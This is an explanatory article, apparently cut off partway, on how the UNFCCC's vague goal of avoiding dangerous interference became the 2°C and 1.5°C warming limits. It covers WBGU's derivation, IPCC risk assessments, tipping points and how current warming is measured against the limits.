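# Climate Targets and Integrated Assessment Models: Putting Numbers on a Global Goal

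## What "dangerous interference" left undecided

Climate targets are numerical limits on global warming, or on the emissions that cause it, that governments adopt as policy goals. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) are computer models that combine the economy, energy, land and climate. Researchers use them to estimate what a limit would cost and what staying within it would require. The treaty behind both is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which governments adopted in May 1992 and opened for signature a month later at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It came into force in March 1994, and 189 countries had ratified it by the end of 2006 (IPCC, 2007). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments.

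Article 2 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* sets the treaty's goal as the "stabilization of greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere" at a level low enough to avoid "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by people). It adds that governments should reach this level within a period that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production out of danger and allows sustainable economic development to continue.

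The article names one quantity, concentration, but gives no figure or date for it and no measure of danger. The definitions in Article 1, which the IPCC (2007) reprinted, describe adverse effects as those with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, economies or health, but don't specify what counts as significant. The economic test could support either stronger or weaker limits, since both warming and expensive measures against it can hold back development.

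The drafters put off choosing a number for "dangerous interference." Oppenheimer and Petsonk (2005), in *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, traced the wording to a 1989 ministerial conference at Noordwijk, where the Dutch government proposed holding concentrations at levels that would keep climate change tolerable. Most negotiators accepted this, but some wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer, and the conference added one. Austria then pressed for a long-term objective in the treaty because its delegates had noticed that the ozone agreements of the 1980s lacked a measurable one. The drafters also left open how to arrive at the number. One former American negotiator told Oppenheimer and Petsonk that those who wanted a purely economic definition of danger "lost" when the binding text went through without a requirement to calculate costs. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky read the same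 text as neutral, so a change that people can adapt to might count as harmless.

### Gases, concentrations and warming

Greenhouse gases, chiefly carbon dioxide (CO2), methane and nitrous oxide, let sunlight in and trap part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off. Concentration is the amount of a gas in the air, measured here in parts per million (ppm), while emissions are the amount that people add each year. The concentration of CO2 was 354 ppm in 1990 and about 377 ppm in early 2005, according to figures a British minister gave at a conference in Exeter. *Avoiding Dangerous Climate Change* (Schellnhuber, Cramer and colleagues, 2006) collects the conference's papers. Scientists often convert the other gases into "CO2 equivalents", the amount of CO2 that would have the same warming effect.

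Politicians have confused concentrations with emissions. In 1986 a group of American senators asked their environment agency to study how to stabilise emissions, although their leader on the subject, John Chafee, meant concentrations. Oppenheimer and Petsonk found that this confusion complicated climate policy until the adoption of the 1992 treaty. Stabilising concentrations requires much deeper cuts than stabilising emissions. The IPCC estimated in 1990 that holding CO2 at that year's concentration would take emission cuts of 60 percent or more. In the treaty, industrialised countries undertook only to "aim at" bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, which would still have left the concentration rising.

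Even with steady emissions, the concentration of CO2 would have kept rising because the gas accumulates in the atmosphere. The US National Research Council explained in 1979 that the oceans would take up most of the CO2 if people emitted it slowly enough, but that a large fraction stays in the air when emissions are fast and growing. Much of that fraction remains for centuries, so the total of past emissions matters far more than any single year's. Later research found that warming rises almost in proportion to this total. Scientists call the ratio of warming to total emissions the transient climate response to cumulative emissions (TCRE).

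The goal of net zero comes from the aim of holding the temperature steady, which requires CO2 emissions and deliberate removals to roughly balance. Holding the concentration steady allows some emissions to continue, because the oceans go on absorbing CO2, but the temperature then rises slowly for a long time. Article 2 does not require net zero, and as late as 2005 Oppenheimer and Petsonk thought it plausible to stabilise concentrations for a century or two without ending emissions. They added that lasting stabilisation might need emissions near zero, or new ways of storing carbon.

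Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the CO2 concentration. Each doubling adds about the same amount, so the long-run warming is roughly S × log₂(C/C₀), where S is the sensitivity, C the concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial concentration of about 280 ppm. If the concentration settled at 450 ppm, a sensitivity of 2°C would give about 1.4°C of warming and a sensitivity of 4°C about 2.7°C. Even a treaty that specified an exact concentration would therefore have left the temperature uncertain.

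### The choices behind any number

Turning Article 2 into a figure requires deciding what to measure. The IPCC listed concentration, global mean temperature, sea level and ocean acidification as candidates, and an advisory group in the 1980s proposed a rate of warming, a tenth of a degree per decade. Oppenheimer and Petsonk saw several advantages in concentration: the treaty mentions it, it fluctuates less around its trend than temperature does, and it changes before the climate does. Governments nevertheless settled on temperature, which looks closer to the actual damage. But Oppenheimer and Petsonk pointed out that people and ecosystems experience local conditions, which a global average hides. *2°C*, a history of that target by Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), likewise describes global temperature as an aggregate of countless local conditions that is hard to picture and hard to predict.

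The level at which interference becomes dangerous was also left undecided, and here it matters which kind of limit is meant. In a 2004 concept paper that the IPCC (2009) reprinted, Anand Patwardhan, Stephen Schneider and Serguei Semenov separated limits that people choose from limits that lie in the climate system. The sea rises smoothly, so no physical event marks where the rise becomes unacceptable, and a rise that one country can cope with may be unacceptable to a small island state. An ice sheet, however, may have a tipping point beyond which it keeps shrinking on its own, whether or not anyone has chosen that point as a limit.

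Tipping points are hard to locate, although they seem to offer a firmer basis for a target. For the West Antarctic ice sheet, Oppenheimer and Petsonk found estimates ranging from about 2°C to about 10°C of warming around Antarctica, with disintegration starting in about a century or only after millennia. Coral bleaching was already under way, but the economic losses seemed perhaps too local for governments to agree to define danger by damage to reefs. The proposals that Oppenheimer and Petsonk reviewed implied limits ranging from 1 to 4°C of warming and from 450 to 700 ppm of CO2 equivalents.

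A level also means little without a probability. Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov showed why with an example based on the Greenland ice sheet. Suppose the best estimate is that the ice sheet becomes unstable at 3°C of regional warming. Because that estimate is uncertain, the chance of instability rises gradually with temperature. In their illustration, the same evidence gives a limit of about 1°C for someone who wants 90 percent confidence that the ice sheet will stay stable, and about 5°C for someone who waits for 90 percent confidence that it will fail. More research could narrow that range but could not settle which end to use.

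The time period considered matters as much. Jason Lowe and colleagues reported at the Exeter conference that even with CO2 held at 450 ppm, 5 percent of their model cases ended in the complete and irreversible melting of the Greenland ice sheet, which would raise the sea by about 7 metres over millennia. Whether 450 ppm is dangerous depends on how much a one-in-twenty chance of such a loss counts when most of the harm would fall on people born thousands of years from now, and Article 2 contains no time horizon that would settle this. The speed of change raises a separate difficulty, because a forest that could adapt to two degrees of warming over several centuries may not be able to do so in one.

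Last, someone has to decide whose losses count. Farhana Yamin, Joel Smith and Ian Burton, in the volume that Schellnhuber and colleagues edited, considered scales from the whole planet down to a single village. A global standard can conceal a regional disaster. World harvests may grow, for example, while one country loses the ability to feed itself. But the finer the scale, the less climate change it takes to qualify as dangerous, until almost any change does, because some community is already suffering from it. They cited indigenous communities in the Arctic as a current example.

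The choice of unit for measuring losses raises the same problem. The 2004 concept paper borrowed five measures from earlier work by Schneider and others: money, human lives, quality of life, species, and the fairness of the distribution. Economists can price traded goods, but they agree little on how to price the rest. Patwardhan and his co-authors therefore wanted analysts to report each kind of loss separately before adding them up, and to show how they added them.

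### Evidence and value judgments

The IPCC has long separated its own work from the decision about what is dangerous. In its Third Assessment Report of 2001, it wrote that researchers can supply essential evidence, but that decisions about danger are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". In their 2004 concept paper, Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov divided the work into steps: identify the important parts of the climate system, trace how changes in them affect human well-being, establish which outcomes are critical, and calculate the temperatures or rates of change that would bring those outcomes about. They classed every step as scientific assessment except the choice of critical outcomes, in which value judgments often play an essential part.

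The division is useful but a bit too neat. The paper's Greenland example includes a value judgment in the final calculation, because somebody has to pick 1°C or 5°C. Tracing effects on well-being involves another, because somebody has to pick the measures of loss. The paper partly acknowledges this when it describes setting acceptable risk as a mixture of factual and normative processes. Without taking a side, scientists can calculate the limit that follows from a given outcome, probability and period.

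Tony Blair, then British prime minister, asked the Exeter conference what level of greenhouse gases was "self-evidently too much". The editors of the conference volume declined to name a level and wrote that scientific evidence alone could not identify one. Yamin, Smith and Burton were more sympathetic to the question. They thought scientists had to do more than say that different impacts can't be compared, and that policy-makers had to say which impacts and which scales they cared about most.

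None of this rules out a single temperature limit. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) quotes the climate scientist Richard Betts, who compared such a limit to a speed limit. The danger at any speed depends on the road, the weather and the driver, but a separate limit for every case would be unworkable, so authorities use judgment and experience to set a general one. The comparison helps explain why a simple rule is useful, but it is weaker on experience, because road authorities have records of accidents at every speed, while no society has lived through 3°C of global warming.

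### From danger to national pledges

A government cannot decide what to do about its power stations from a limit alone. Oppenheimer and Petsonk described the steps needed as inferences from the objective to limits on climate change, from those to limits on concentrations, and from concentrations to emission pathways. They judged the uncertainty to be greatest in the first step, which turns a notion of danger into a physical limit.

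Governments now express danger as a limit on global mean warming above the 1850–1900 average. Scientists convert the limit into a remaining carbon budget, the net CO2 that people can still emit with a given probability of keeping warming below the limit. Modellers spread this budget over the coming decades as emission pathways, and national governments then pledge what they will do.

Each conversion leaves room for choice. White House environmental advisers wrote in 1981 that "a limitless number of scenarios" for burning fossil fuels could lead to the same CO2 level, and that faster growth at first would mean an earlier and steeper decline. Dividing a global total among countries leaves even more room, because the total does not determine any country's share. Governments have also started from what they thought they could manage. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for industrial countries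 to cut CO2 emissions by 20 percent by 2005, a figure shaped more by political and economic feasibility than by any estimate of danger.

Two ways of using models go back to questions in a 1977 American report. The meteorologist J. Murray Mitchell asked which scenarios would have "unacceptable" consequences, and Philip Abelson, in the foreword, asked how much CO2 would give an optimum climate. Cost-benefit models address Abelson's question by comparing the cost of cutting emissions with the money value of the avoided damage to calculate an optimum. Process-based models are closer to Mitchell's question, because modellers mostly take a limit as given and use a detailed picture of energy and land to look for low-cost ways of meeting it.

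Some researchers now study this chain as a possible model for gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. People who worry about that loss are in roughly the same position as the drafters of Article 2 in 1992. They can describe what they want to avoid, but they haven't agreed on which variable to measure or what level of it would be dangerous.

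## How 2°C and 1.5°C became the limits

Governments eventually chose to limit the rise in global mean temperature to 2°C, and later added 1.5°C. The 2°C figure did not come from a scientific body that had established it as dangerous. Cointe and colleagues traced it through research papers and negotiating texts but found no clear origin. It appeared in several places from the 1970s on, often as a working assumption, and gained authority as people repeated it. Some early users explained how they arrived at it, but they had quite different ideas of danger.

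### Past climates as a guide

The American economist William Nordhaus seems to have been the first to mention the 2°C figure. In *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (Nordhaus, 1975), he needed a limit on CO2 for a model of world energy supply and knew of nobody who had proposed one. CO2 does not poison people until it reaches about 20,000 ppm, some 60 times the concentration at the time, so the harm had to come mainly through the climate. As a first approximation, he thought it reasonable to keep the climate well within its normal long-term range. Global temperature had swung by about 5°C between climatic regimes, and the 1970s were already near the warm end. A further rise of more than 2 or 3°C would therefore take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years.

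Nordhaus set his limit at a doubling of CO2 rather than at 2°C of warming, and also tried increases of 50 and 200 percent. Published estimates put the warming from a doubling at between 0.6 and 2.4°C, which seemed tolerable. He also accepted a doubling because the oceans would draw the concentration down again once people stopped burning fossil fuels, and because people could take CO2 back out of the air if necessary. He called this way of setting a standard "deeply unsatisfactory" and was not certain that he had even judged the desirable direction of change correctly. The standard also depended on those low estimates of warming. The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling, is now 3°C, which is roughly the warming he wanted to avoid.

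The Stockholm Environment Institute looked at impacts instead. In a 1990 report, its researchers considered limits on sea level, CO2 and temperature, and suggested 2°C as the upper limit for avoiding the worst effects. Carbon Brief quotes their warning that warming beyond 1°C "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and cause extensive damage to ecosystems. One of the report's editors, Rob Swart, then proposed a traffic-light scheme with the Dutch researcher Pier Vellinga, in which 2°C marked the start of dangerous change. Cointe and colleagues regard that choice as mainly a way to show how a long-term goal might work. The 2°C figure spread from there, while the warning about 1°C got much less attention.

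### The WBGU's tolerable window

The fullest early derivation is in *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* (1995), which WBGU, the German government's scientific advisory council on global change, wrote for the first conference of the climate treaty's members, in Berlin. WBGU first decided how much stress nature and society could bear, then looked for the climates that would stay within those bounds, and finally calculated the emissions that would produce them. Most earlier calculations had run in the opposite direction, from assumptions about population and economic growth to emissions and then to a climate. In 1999 Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues published WBGU's method in English, with its equations, in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*. The "window" is the set of acceptable climates, defined by limits on temperature and on the speed of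 warming.

WBGU derived its temperature limit from a principle it called the preservation of Creation. Present-day ecosystems developed within the temperature range of the later Quaternary, the most recent geological period, and the council expected them to change drastically if the climate left that range. The global mean had ranged from 10.4°C in the last ice age to 16.1°C in the Eem, a warm period about 125,000 years ago. WBGU extended this range by half a degree at each end, to 9.9–16.6°C. By the council's figures, the global mean in 1995 was 15.3°C, 1.3°C below the upper limit. Petschel-Held and colleagues put the pre-industrial level at 14.6°C, which is 2°C below that limit.

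Without the added half degree, the ceiling would be 16.1°C and the same argument would yield a limit of 1.5°C. WBGU described the margin as a precaution, but at the warm end it loosens the limit. Elsewhere in the statement, the council said it had deliberately drawn all the bounds generously, so that the emission cuts it calculated would be a minimum that nobody could dismiss as alarmist.

The argument from past climates also has a weakness whatever margin is chosen, because a temperature within the past range can still be disastrous for today's societies. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the last warm period was 0.5 to 1.5°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, and that the sea level was probably 5 to 10 metres higher than today's. Many species survived that climate, but there were no coastal cities then.

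#### How fast the climate may warm

WBGU based the second limit on the principle that climate change should not impose unreasonable costs. Economists expected serious social disruption if damage and adaptation together cost 3 to 5 percent of gross world product each year, and the council set its ceiling at 5 percent. For comparison, it noted that West Germany was then transferring about 5 percent of national product to the East each year. Most studies estimated that a doubling of CO2, with warming of about 0.2°C per decade, would cost 1 to 2 percent, but they ignored droughts, floods, storms and interactions with problems such as soil degradation. WBGU judged that including these could raise the cost of warming at 0.2°C per decade to the full 5 percent, so it made that rate the limit.

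That last step multiplies the published costs by between 2.5 and 5, with no calculation to support the factor. WBGU called its damage assumptions an "educated guess" and added a second argument that did not depend on economics. Ecosystems probably struggle to adapt to more than 0.1°C of warming per decade, and even if they are twice as resilient, the limit is again 0.2°C per decade.

The permitted rate also shrinks as the ceiling comes closer, because adaptation gets harder. In the last degree below the ceiling the rule is:

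maximum rate = 0.2 × √(16.6 − T) °C per decade,

where T is the global mean temperature. With half a degree to go the climate may warm by 0.14°C per decade, with a quarter of a degree to go by 0.1°C, and at 16.6°C it may not warm at all. In 1995 WBGU put the actual rate at about 0.07°C per decade. Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in 2025 that human activity was warming the planet by about 0.27°C per decade. Governments never adopted a limit on the rate, so this part of the window, which the world has already left, has dropped out of the debate.

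#### Back to emissions

The last step runs from the climate to emissions. Petschel-Held and colleagues used a simple model of the carbon cycle and the temperature. If the temperature settles at the ceiling, 2°C above the pre-industrial level, the concentration of CO2 has to settle at

290 × e^(0.195 × 2) ≈ 429 ppm,

where 290 ppm is their pre-industrial concentration and 0.195 comes from the model's settings for how strongly the temperature responds to CO2. That is a rise of 139 ppm. In the long run the model requires about 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon for each extra ppm, because the oceans eventually absorb most of what people emit. The total comes to about 1,975 billion tonnes. People had already emitted 426 billion by 1995, which leaves about 1,550 billion. (A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of CO2.) WBGU's own figure was just under 1,600 billion, and it thought that other plausible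 settings could raise this to about 2,000 billion.

Because the total is finite, emissions must eventually fall almost to zero, whatever the exact figure, as WBGU concluded in 1995. Much of the total also becomes available only over many centuries, as the oceans take up carbon. The council compared two paths for the first 200 years. If emissions kept growing as they had been, the climate would reach the edge of the window in less than 30 years, and the world would then have to cut emissions by about 40 percent within a few years. If emissions instead fell by a little under 1 percent a year after a five-year transition, the climate would stay inside the window. The first path allows 820 billion tonnes of carbon over the two centuries, about 2 percent more than the 802 billion allowed by the second, but it requires a sudden cut that the council thought the world economy could not manage.

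The calculation left out every greenhouse gas except CO2. In the English summary of its *Scenario for the derivation of global CO2-reduction targets and implementation strategies* (1995), WBGU called the exercise a "Gedankenexperiment", a thought experiment. Petschel-Held and colleagues stressed that the choice of window could not be purely scientific. They valued the method because it kept the judgments separate from the physics, so anyone who dislikes the result has to say which assumption they would change. By that standard the derivation works well, since a reader can find the half degree that separates 1.5 from 2°C. WBGU (2003) later drew on wider evidence, examining ecosystems, food and water, the economy, health and large singular events before arriving at its limit for warming.

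### Adoption, from Brussels to Cancun

In 1996, the European Union's environment ministers became the first political body to adopt the 2°C limit. They declared that global temperatures "should not exceed 2 degrees above pre-industrial level", and that CO2 concentrations below 550 ppm should therefore guide efforts to cut emissions. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, was among those who signed.

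The 2°C limit and the 550 ppm concentration did not fit together well. A concentration of 550 ppm is almost double the preindustrial level of 280 ppm, so it keeps warming to 2°C only if climate sensitivity is about 2°C or less. With a sensitivity of 2.5°C, the eventual warming would be about 2.4°C, and with 3°C, about 2.9°C. In 2001 the IPCC matched the European limit with roughly 450 ppm of CO2, or 550 ppm once the other greenhouse gases are included. By the time of the Copenhagen negotiations, most people linked 2°C with 450 ppm. The same temperature limit now required much deeper emissions cuts, without any government having needed to vote on the change.

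The limit then received little attention for almost a decade. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission targets for industrialised countries, does not mention it, and negotiators concentrated on getting the protocol into force. The European Union revived its proposal in 2005. In 2008, American diplomats reportedly had references to 2°C removed from a draft summit statement of the G8, the group of large industrial economies.

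Delegates at Copenhagen in December 2009 discussed a set of linked numbers: a temperature, a concentration, a year in which emissions would peak, and percentage cuts for 2020 and 2050. They kept only the temperature. Cointe and colleagues explain this partly by temperature's connection to both climate damage and emissions, which made it useful to people working on either. It is also easier to understand than a concentration. But they think its imprecision helped too. A concentration target would have fixed fairly closely how much carbon the world could still emit, and large emerging economies did not want to agree to that before they knew how it would be shared. China had tried to move the discussion to energy efficiency and found little support. The emerging economies accepted a 2°C limit, which left open how the remaining emissions would be divided.

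In the Copenhagen Accord, leaders wrote of "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Scientists had described the risks at that level but had not explicitly recommended 2°C as a limit, and the IPCC had cited it as a European proposal. Politicians and scientists each attributed the number to the other, and according to Cointe and colleagues, neither claimed it as their own. The limit became formal policy a year later, in the Cancun Agreements of 2010.

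### Why governments added 1.5°C

The small island states had objected to 2°C from early on. In 2009 they asked for 1.5°C, and Bolivia asked for 1°C. Governments adopted neither, but in Cancun they agreed to review the 2°C limit and consider strengthening it to 1.5°C. The review included a structured dialogue, in which more than 70 experts answered negotiators' questions between 2013 and 2015. Campaign groups also argued for 1.5°C in this period, for example in AirClim's *Adequacy and feasibility of the 1.5°C long-term global limit* (2013).

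In May 2015, the dialogue's two leaders recommended treating 2°C as a line of defence, with less warming always preferable, rather than as a guard rail with safety on one side and danger on the other. This broke with the German tradition. WBGU's *Climate Protection as a World Citizen Movement* (2014) still described a "2°C guard rail" beyond which unacceptable impacts were likely to escalate. The two leaders admitted that the evidence on 1.5°C was less robust than that on 2°C, but still advised governments to push the line as low as possible.

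By the Paris conference in December 2015, more than a hundred countries supported a 1.5°C limit. Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge, and members together aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Governments at the conference also invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on ways to stay within it. The IPCC published its special report in October 2018, almost three years after governments adopted the goal.

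Critics sometimes cite this order of events as proof that the number is political, and it is, but so is any answer to the question that Article 2 left open. A stronger criticism is that in 2015 governments knew rather little about what limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C would require, or how much harm it would avoid. The islands had good reasons to ask for the lower limit, since they were defending their territory, but a systematic comparison of the two limits came only afterwards.

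The IPCC concluded that warming of 2°C would do more harm than warming of 1.5°C. The world would probably lose a further 70 to 90 percent of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5°C, and more than 99 percent at 2°C. Between 1.5°C and 2°C, the share of species losing over half of their suitable range would rise from 8 to 16 percent for plants and from 6 to 18 percent for insects. The Arctic Ocean would be free of ice about one summer in a century at 1.5°C and at least one in a decade at 2°C. Sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimetres lower at 1.5°C, which would expose up to 10 million fewer people to the risks of sea level rise.

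### Reasons for concern

The IPCC brings such findings together in a diagram, first published in 2001, that sorts the risks of warming into five "reasons for concern". Each has a vertical bar, with temperature rising from bottom to top. The bars change from white, where nobody can detect an effect, through yellow for moderate risk to red for high risk. Since 2014, purple has marked very high risk, where severe harm comes with irreversible change or little ability to adapt. People call the bars "burning embers". Groups of experts review the literature and use structured judgment, not a formula, to decide where the colours change.

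In its 2018 report the IPCC placed the changes as follows.

| Reason for concern | Examples | Change in risk | Warming at which it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | Coral reefs, Arctic peoples, mountain glaciers | High to very high | 1.5 to 2°C |
| Extreme weather events | Heatwaves, heavy rain, drought | Moderate to high | 1 to 1.5°C |
| Distribution of impacts | Harm that falls on particular regions or poor people | Moderate to high | 1.5 to 2°C |
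| Global aggregate impacts | Total economic damage, worldwide loss of species | Moderate to high | 1.5 to 2.5°C |
| Large-scale singular events | Loss of the Greenland or West Antarctic ice sheet | Moderate to high | 1 to 2.5°C |

Almost every risk is worse at 2°C than at 1.5°C. The risk to threatened systems rises to very high by 2°C, and concern about the unequal distribution of harm rises from moderate to high. The risk from extreme weather is already high at 1.5°C. But none of the five bars in the IPCC's diagram changes colour abruptly at either temperature. A government that cares most about reefs and low-lying islands could conclude that even 1.5°C is too much warming, while one that looks only at total economic damage might tolerate 2°C or a little more. The IPCC does not combine the bars into a single measure of risk, so it leaves the choice between these readings open.

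The colours have moved over time. In the 2001 version, most of the bars turned red at about 2°C, but the IPCC measured that from 1990, when the world had already warmed by about half a degree. Measured from the pre-industrial level, the diagram supported a limit closer to 2.5°C. In 2009 Joel Smith, Stephen Schneider and colleagues updated it and found that substantial risks began at smaller temperature rises than the IPCC had thought. The IPCC lowered most of the transitions between colours again in 2018. If 2°C had been a conclusion from the evidence, it should have fallen as the evidence changed, but for years it stayed the same. Cointe and colleagues observe that by then the number was too firmly established to shift.

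### The dispute over whether the number is arbitrary

The best-known scientific criticism of the 2°C limit is *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016), by Reto Knutti and colleagues. They wrote that no scientific assessment had ever justified 2°C as a safe limit, although the public believes that scientists identified it as one. They added that science alone could not have justified it. Risks increase with temperature, and nothing in the climate as a whole changes abruptly at 2°C.

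Richard Betts's comparison with a speed limit is a fair reply to part of this criticism. Drivers don't believe that a road with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour becomes deadly at 51, but they still see a point in the limit. Similarly, when climate risk rises smoothly, the exact limit is a matter of choice, but a limit is still needed. The comparison does not support claims that science produced the 2°C limit or that 1.9°C is safe. Knutti and colleagues would probably accept most of this. They considered temperature the best quantity for a climate target and found 2°C useful as an anchor for discussion, but they worried that it had not produced the necessary emissions cuts. They also thought the choice between 1.5°C and 2°C mattered little in practice, because both required nearly the same immediate decisions.

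The 2°C limit was not arbitrary in the sense of being chosen without reasons. Nordhaus, the Stockholm researchers and WBGU all gave reasons, which rule out 5°C fairly decisively but can't distinguish 2°C from 1.5°C or perhaps 2.5°C. WBGU's calculation shows this most clearly, because its limit depends on a rounded margin of half a degree.

David Victor and Charles Kennel, in *Ditch the 2°C warming goal* (2014), objected to using surface temperature as the measure. They pointed out that it had risen little since 1998, although the planet had kept gaining heat, most of which went into the oceans. They proposed a set of "vital signs" instead, including CO2 concentration, ocean heat content and high-latitude temperatures. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf replied that a slowdown of some fifteen years was ordinary variability and had no bearing on a long-term limit. He also argued that ocean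 heat would make a poor target because the deep ocean will keep warming for many centuries after the surface temperature has stabilised, so no policy could hold ocean heat steady within a useful period. Ocean heat also has little direct connection with most of the damage people care about, he argued.

Rahmstorf had the stronger argument overall. The slowdown in warming ended almost at once, with record warmth in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Surface temperature also rises nearly in proportion to total CO2 emissions, so governments can estimate how much CO2 a temperature limit allows, which they cannot do as directly with ocean heat. Victor and Kennel were more convincing when they complained that politicians could endorse 2°C and then do very little, because no government controls the global temperature and no single country can miss the limit by itself.

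Another objection is that reducing many harms to one number loses information. In *Governing by targets*, Piero Morseletto, Frank Biermann and Philipp Pattberg (2017) called this *reductio ad unum*, or reduction to one. In their account, 2°C began as a guide to policy, mostly within Europe, and became a symbol after the United Nations endorsed it. They described the target as "disembedded" because it no longer belonged to any shared programme of action, and said governments had accepted it without much debate about what it would require.

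Cointe and colleagues saw the same vagueness as mostly an advantage. They treated 2°C as a "boundary object", a concept that the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer introduced in 1989 for something that different groups can use together without agreeing on what it means. It has to be flexible enough for each group to fit it to its own work, and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. An ecologist can treat 2°C as a level of damage, a modeller as a constraint on emissions and a diplomat as a sign of ambition. They can still work together even though 2°C is compatible with more than one CO2 concentration, depending on the uncertainty and how much risk people accept.

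These two accounts do not really conflict. The target's flexibility let nearly 200 governments agree on a number without committing themselves to much, and Cointe and colleagues acknowledged that temperature was the vaguest and least binding of the options at Copenhagen. Whether this was a good outcome depends on the alternative. The world lost a great deal if governments could have agreed on a concentration with national cuts attached, but the failure of the Copenhagen conference makes it more likely that they would otherwise have had no common goal at all. A number that everyone recognises can also take on a stricter meaning later, as 2°C did when its matching concentration fell from 550 to 450 ppm.

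The objection that one number hides many harms is harder to answer. The five reasons for concern help by separating different kinds of loss, but governments agreed to a temperature limit rather than to limits on each kind of loss. For example, a world that warmed by 1.9°C would stay within the original 2°C limit but lose nearly all of its coral reefs.

### What tipping points add

Much of this dispute would go away if the climate had a large tipping point at a known temperature. Research since Paris has found many possible tipping points but no single threshold. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues, reviewed the evidence for sixteen parts of the climate system. Its best estimate of the tipping point was about 1.5°C for four of them: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, tropical coral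 reefs and the abrupt thaw of northern permafrost. The ranges were wide, from 0.8 to 3°C for Greenland. Other systems seemed more robust, with best estimates of about 3.5°C for the Amazon rainforest and 4°C for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry heat northwards.

This picture is much more worrying than the one in the Third Assessment Report of 2001, and it strengthens the case for 1.5°C over 2°C. But it does not make 1.5°C a physical boundary. The four estimates cluster near that number, but each is the middle of a range that begins well below it, so there is already some chance of tipping. Warm-water reefs may already have passed their threshold. The *Global Tipping Points Report* of 2025, by an international group led by Tim Lenton, concluded that they probably tip at around 1.2°C, and the world had by then warmed by about 1.4°C.

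Some researchers doubt that tipping points should guide the choice of limit. Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in 2024 that the term covers too many different processes, some of which take centuries and some of which may be reversible, and that talk of thresholds can distract from damage that grows steadily. Their caution is sensible for Greenland, where losing all the ice would take thousands of years even after the tipping point, but it matters less for reefs, which can die within a few hot summers.

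Some researchers have nevertheless called for a lower limit again because of the ice sheets. In *Warming of +1.5°C is too high for polar ice sheets* (2025), Chris Stokes and colleagues compared satellite records, past warm periods and models. They concluded that even the warming of recent years, about 1.2°C, would probably raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries if it lasted, and that a safer limit is near 1°C or below. The Stockholm researchers had warned about the same temperature in 1990, before the world reached it. Because warming has now passed 1°C, governments would have to bring the temperature back down to meet that limit.

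## From a temperature limit to a remaining carbon budget

To work out how much CO2 a temperature limit still allows, scientists must estimate how much of the permitted warming has already happened. The estimate depends on the baseline, the averaging period and the treatment of natural temperature swings. Differences of hundredths of a degree matter because little of the permitted warming remains.

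### Measuring warming against the limit

The Paris limits apply to warming above "pre-industrial levels", which the agreement does not define. Scientists use the average for 1850–1900, the earliest period with enough thermometer readings to estimate a global temperature. People were already burning coal by then. A little warming probably took place between 1750 and 1850, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), the latest yearly update of the IPCC's main figures. An earlier baseline would therefore put the world slightly closer to the limits.

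A single year's temperature is a poor guide to where the climate stands. The year 2024 was 1.51°C (±0.13°C) warmer than the baseline, and 2025 was 1.39°C warmer. Judged by single years, the world would have exceeded the 1.5°C limit in 2024 and fallen back below it in 2025, even though CO2 emissions were still around record levels. Much of the difference came from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and temporarily raises the global average temperature.

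To remove such swings, researchers estimate human-induced warming by comparing observed temperatures with the patterns that greenhouse gases, air pollution, volcanoes and the sun should each produce. Forster and colleagues combine three statistical methods and put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, with a likely range of 1.1 to 1.7°C. In 2024 it was about 0.15°C below observed warming, a gap that Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* attributes to El Niño and unusually warm water in the North Atlantic. In 2022 it was 0.06°C above observed warming.

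Natural swings in temperature mostly cancel out over ten years. Observed warming for 2016–2025 was 1.26°C, of which 1.24°C was human-induced. Greenhouse gases alone would have brought warming for that decade to more than 1.5°C, but aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, offset some of it by reflecting sunlight.

The Paris Agreement also gives no averaging period. In 2021 the IPCC used 20-year averages and dated the crossing of a limit to the middle of the first 20-year period whose average was above it. That definition is sound, but nobody could confirm a crossing until about ten years afterwards. Richard Betts and colleagues suggested in 2023 that scientists combine the last ten years of observations with a forecast for the next ten. Extending the current trend gives much the same answer sooner. Human-induced warming is 0.13°C short of 1.5°C and rising at 0.27°C per decade, which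 would close the gap in about five years, so Forster and colleagues expect the crossing around 2030.

The Paris goal concerns the long-term temperature, so 2024 did not breach it, but the year was still a bad sign. Emanuele Bevacqua and colleagues found in 2025 that the first year above a given temperature level has usually fallen within the first 20-year period whose average reaches that level. According to IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), the policymakers' briefing on the work of Forster and colleagues, another year above 1.5°C is expected within the next four years. In September 2026 the United Nations declared that the world would exceed the long-term limit within years, according to The Straits Times' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

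### Why the total matters more than the timing

Until 2009, most policy discussions converted a temperature limit into a concentration, and then into emissions. The first step was so imprecise that the European 2°C target had been matched with both 550 and 450 ppm. Three papers published in *Nature* in spring 2009 linked temperature to emissions more directly.

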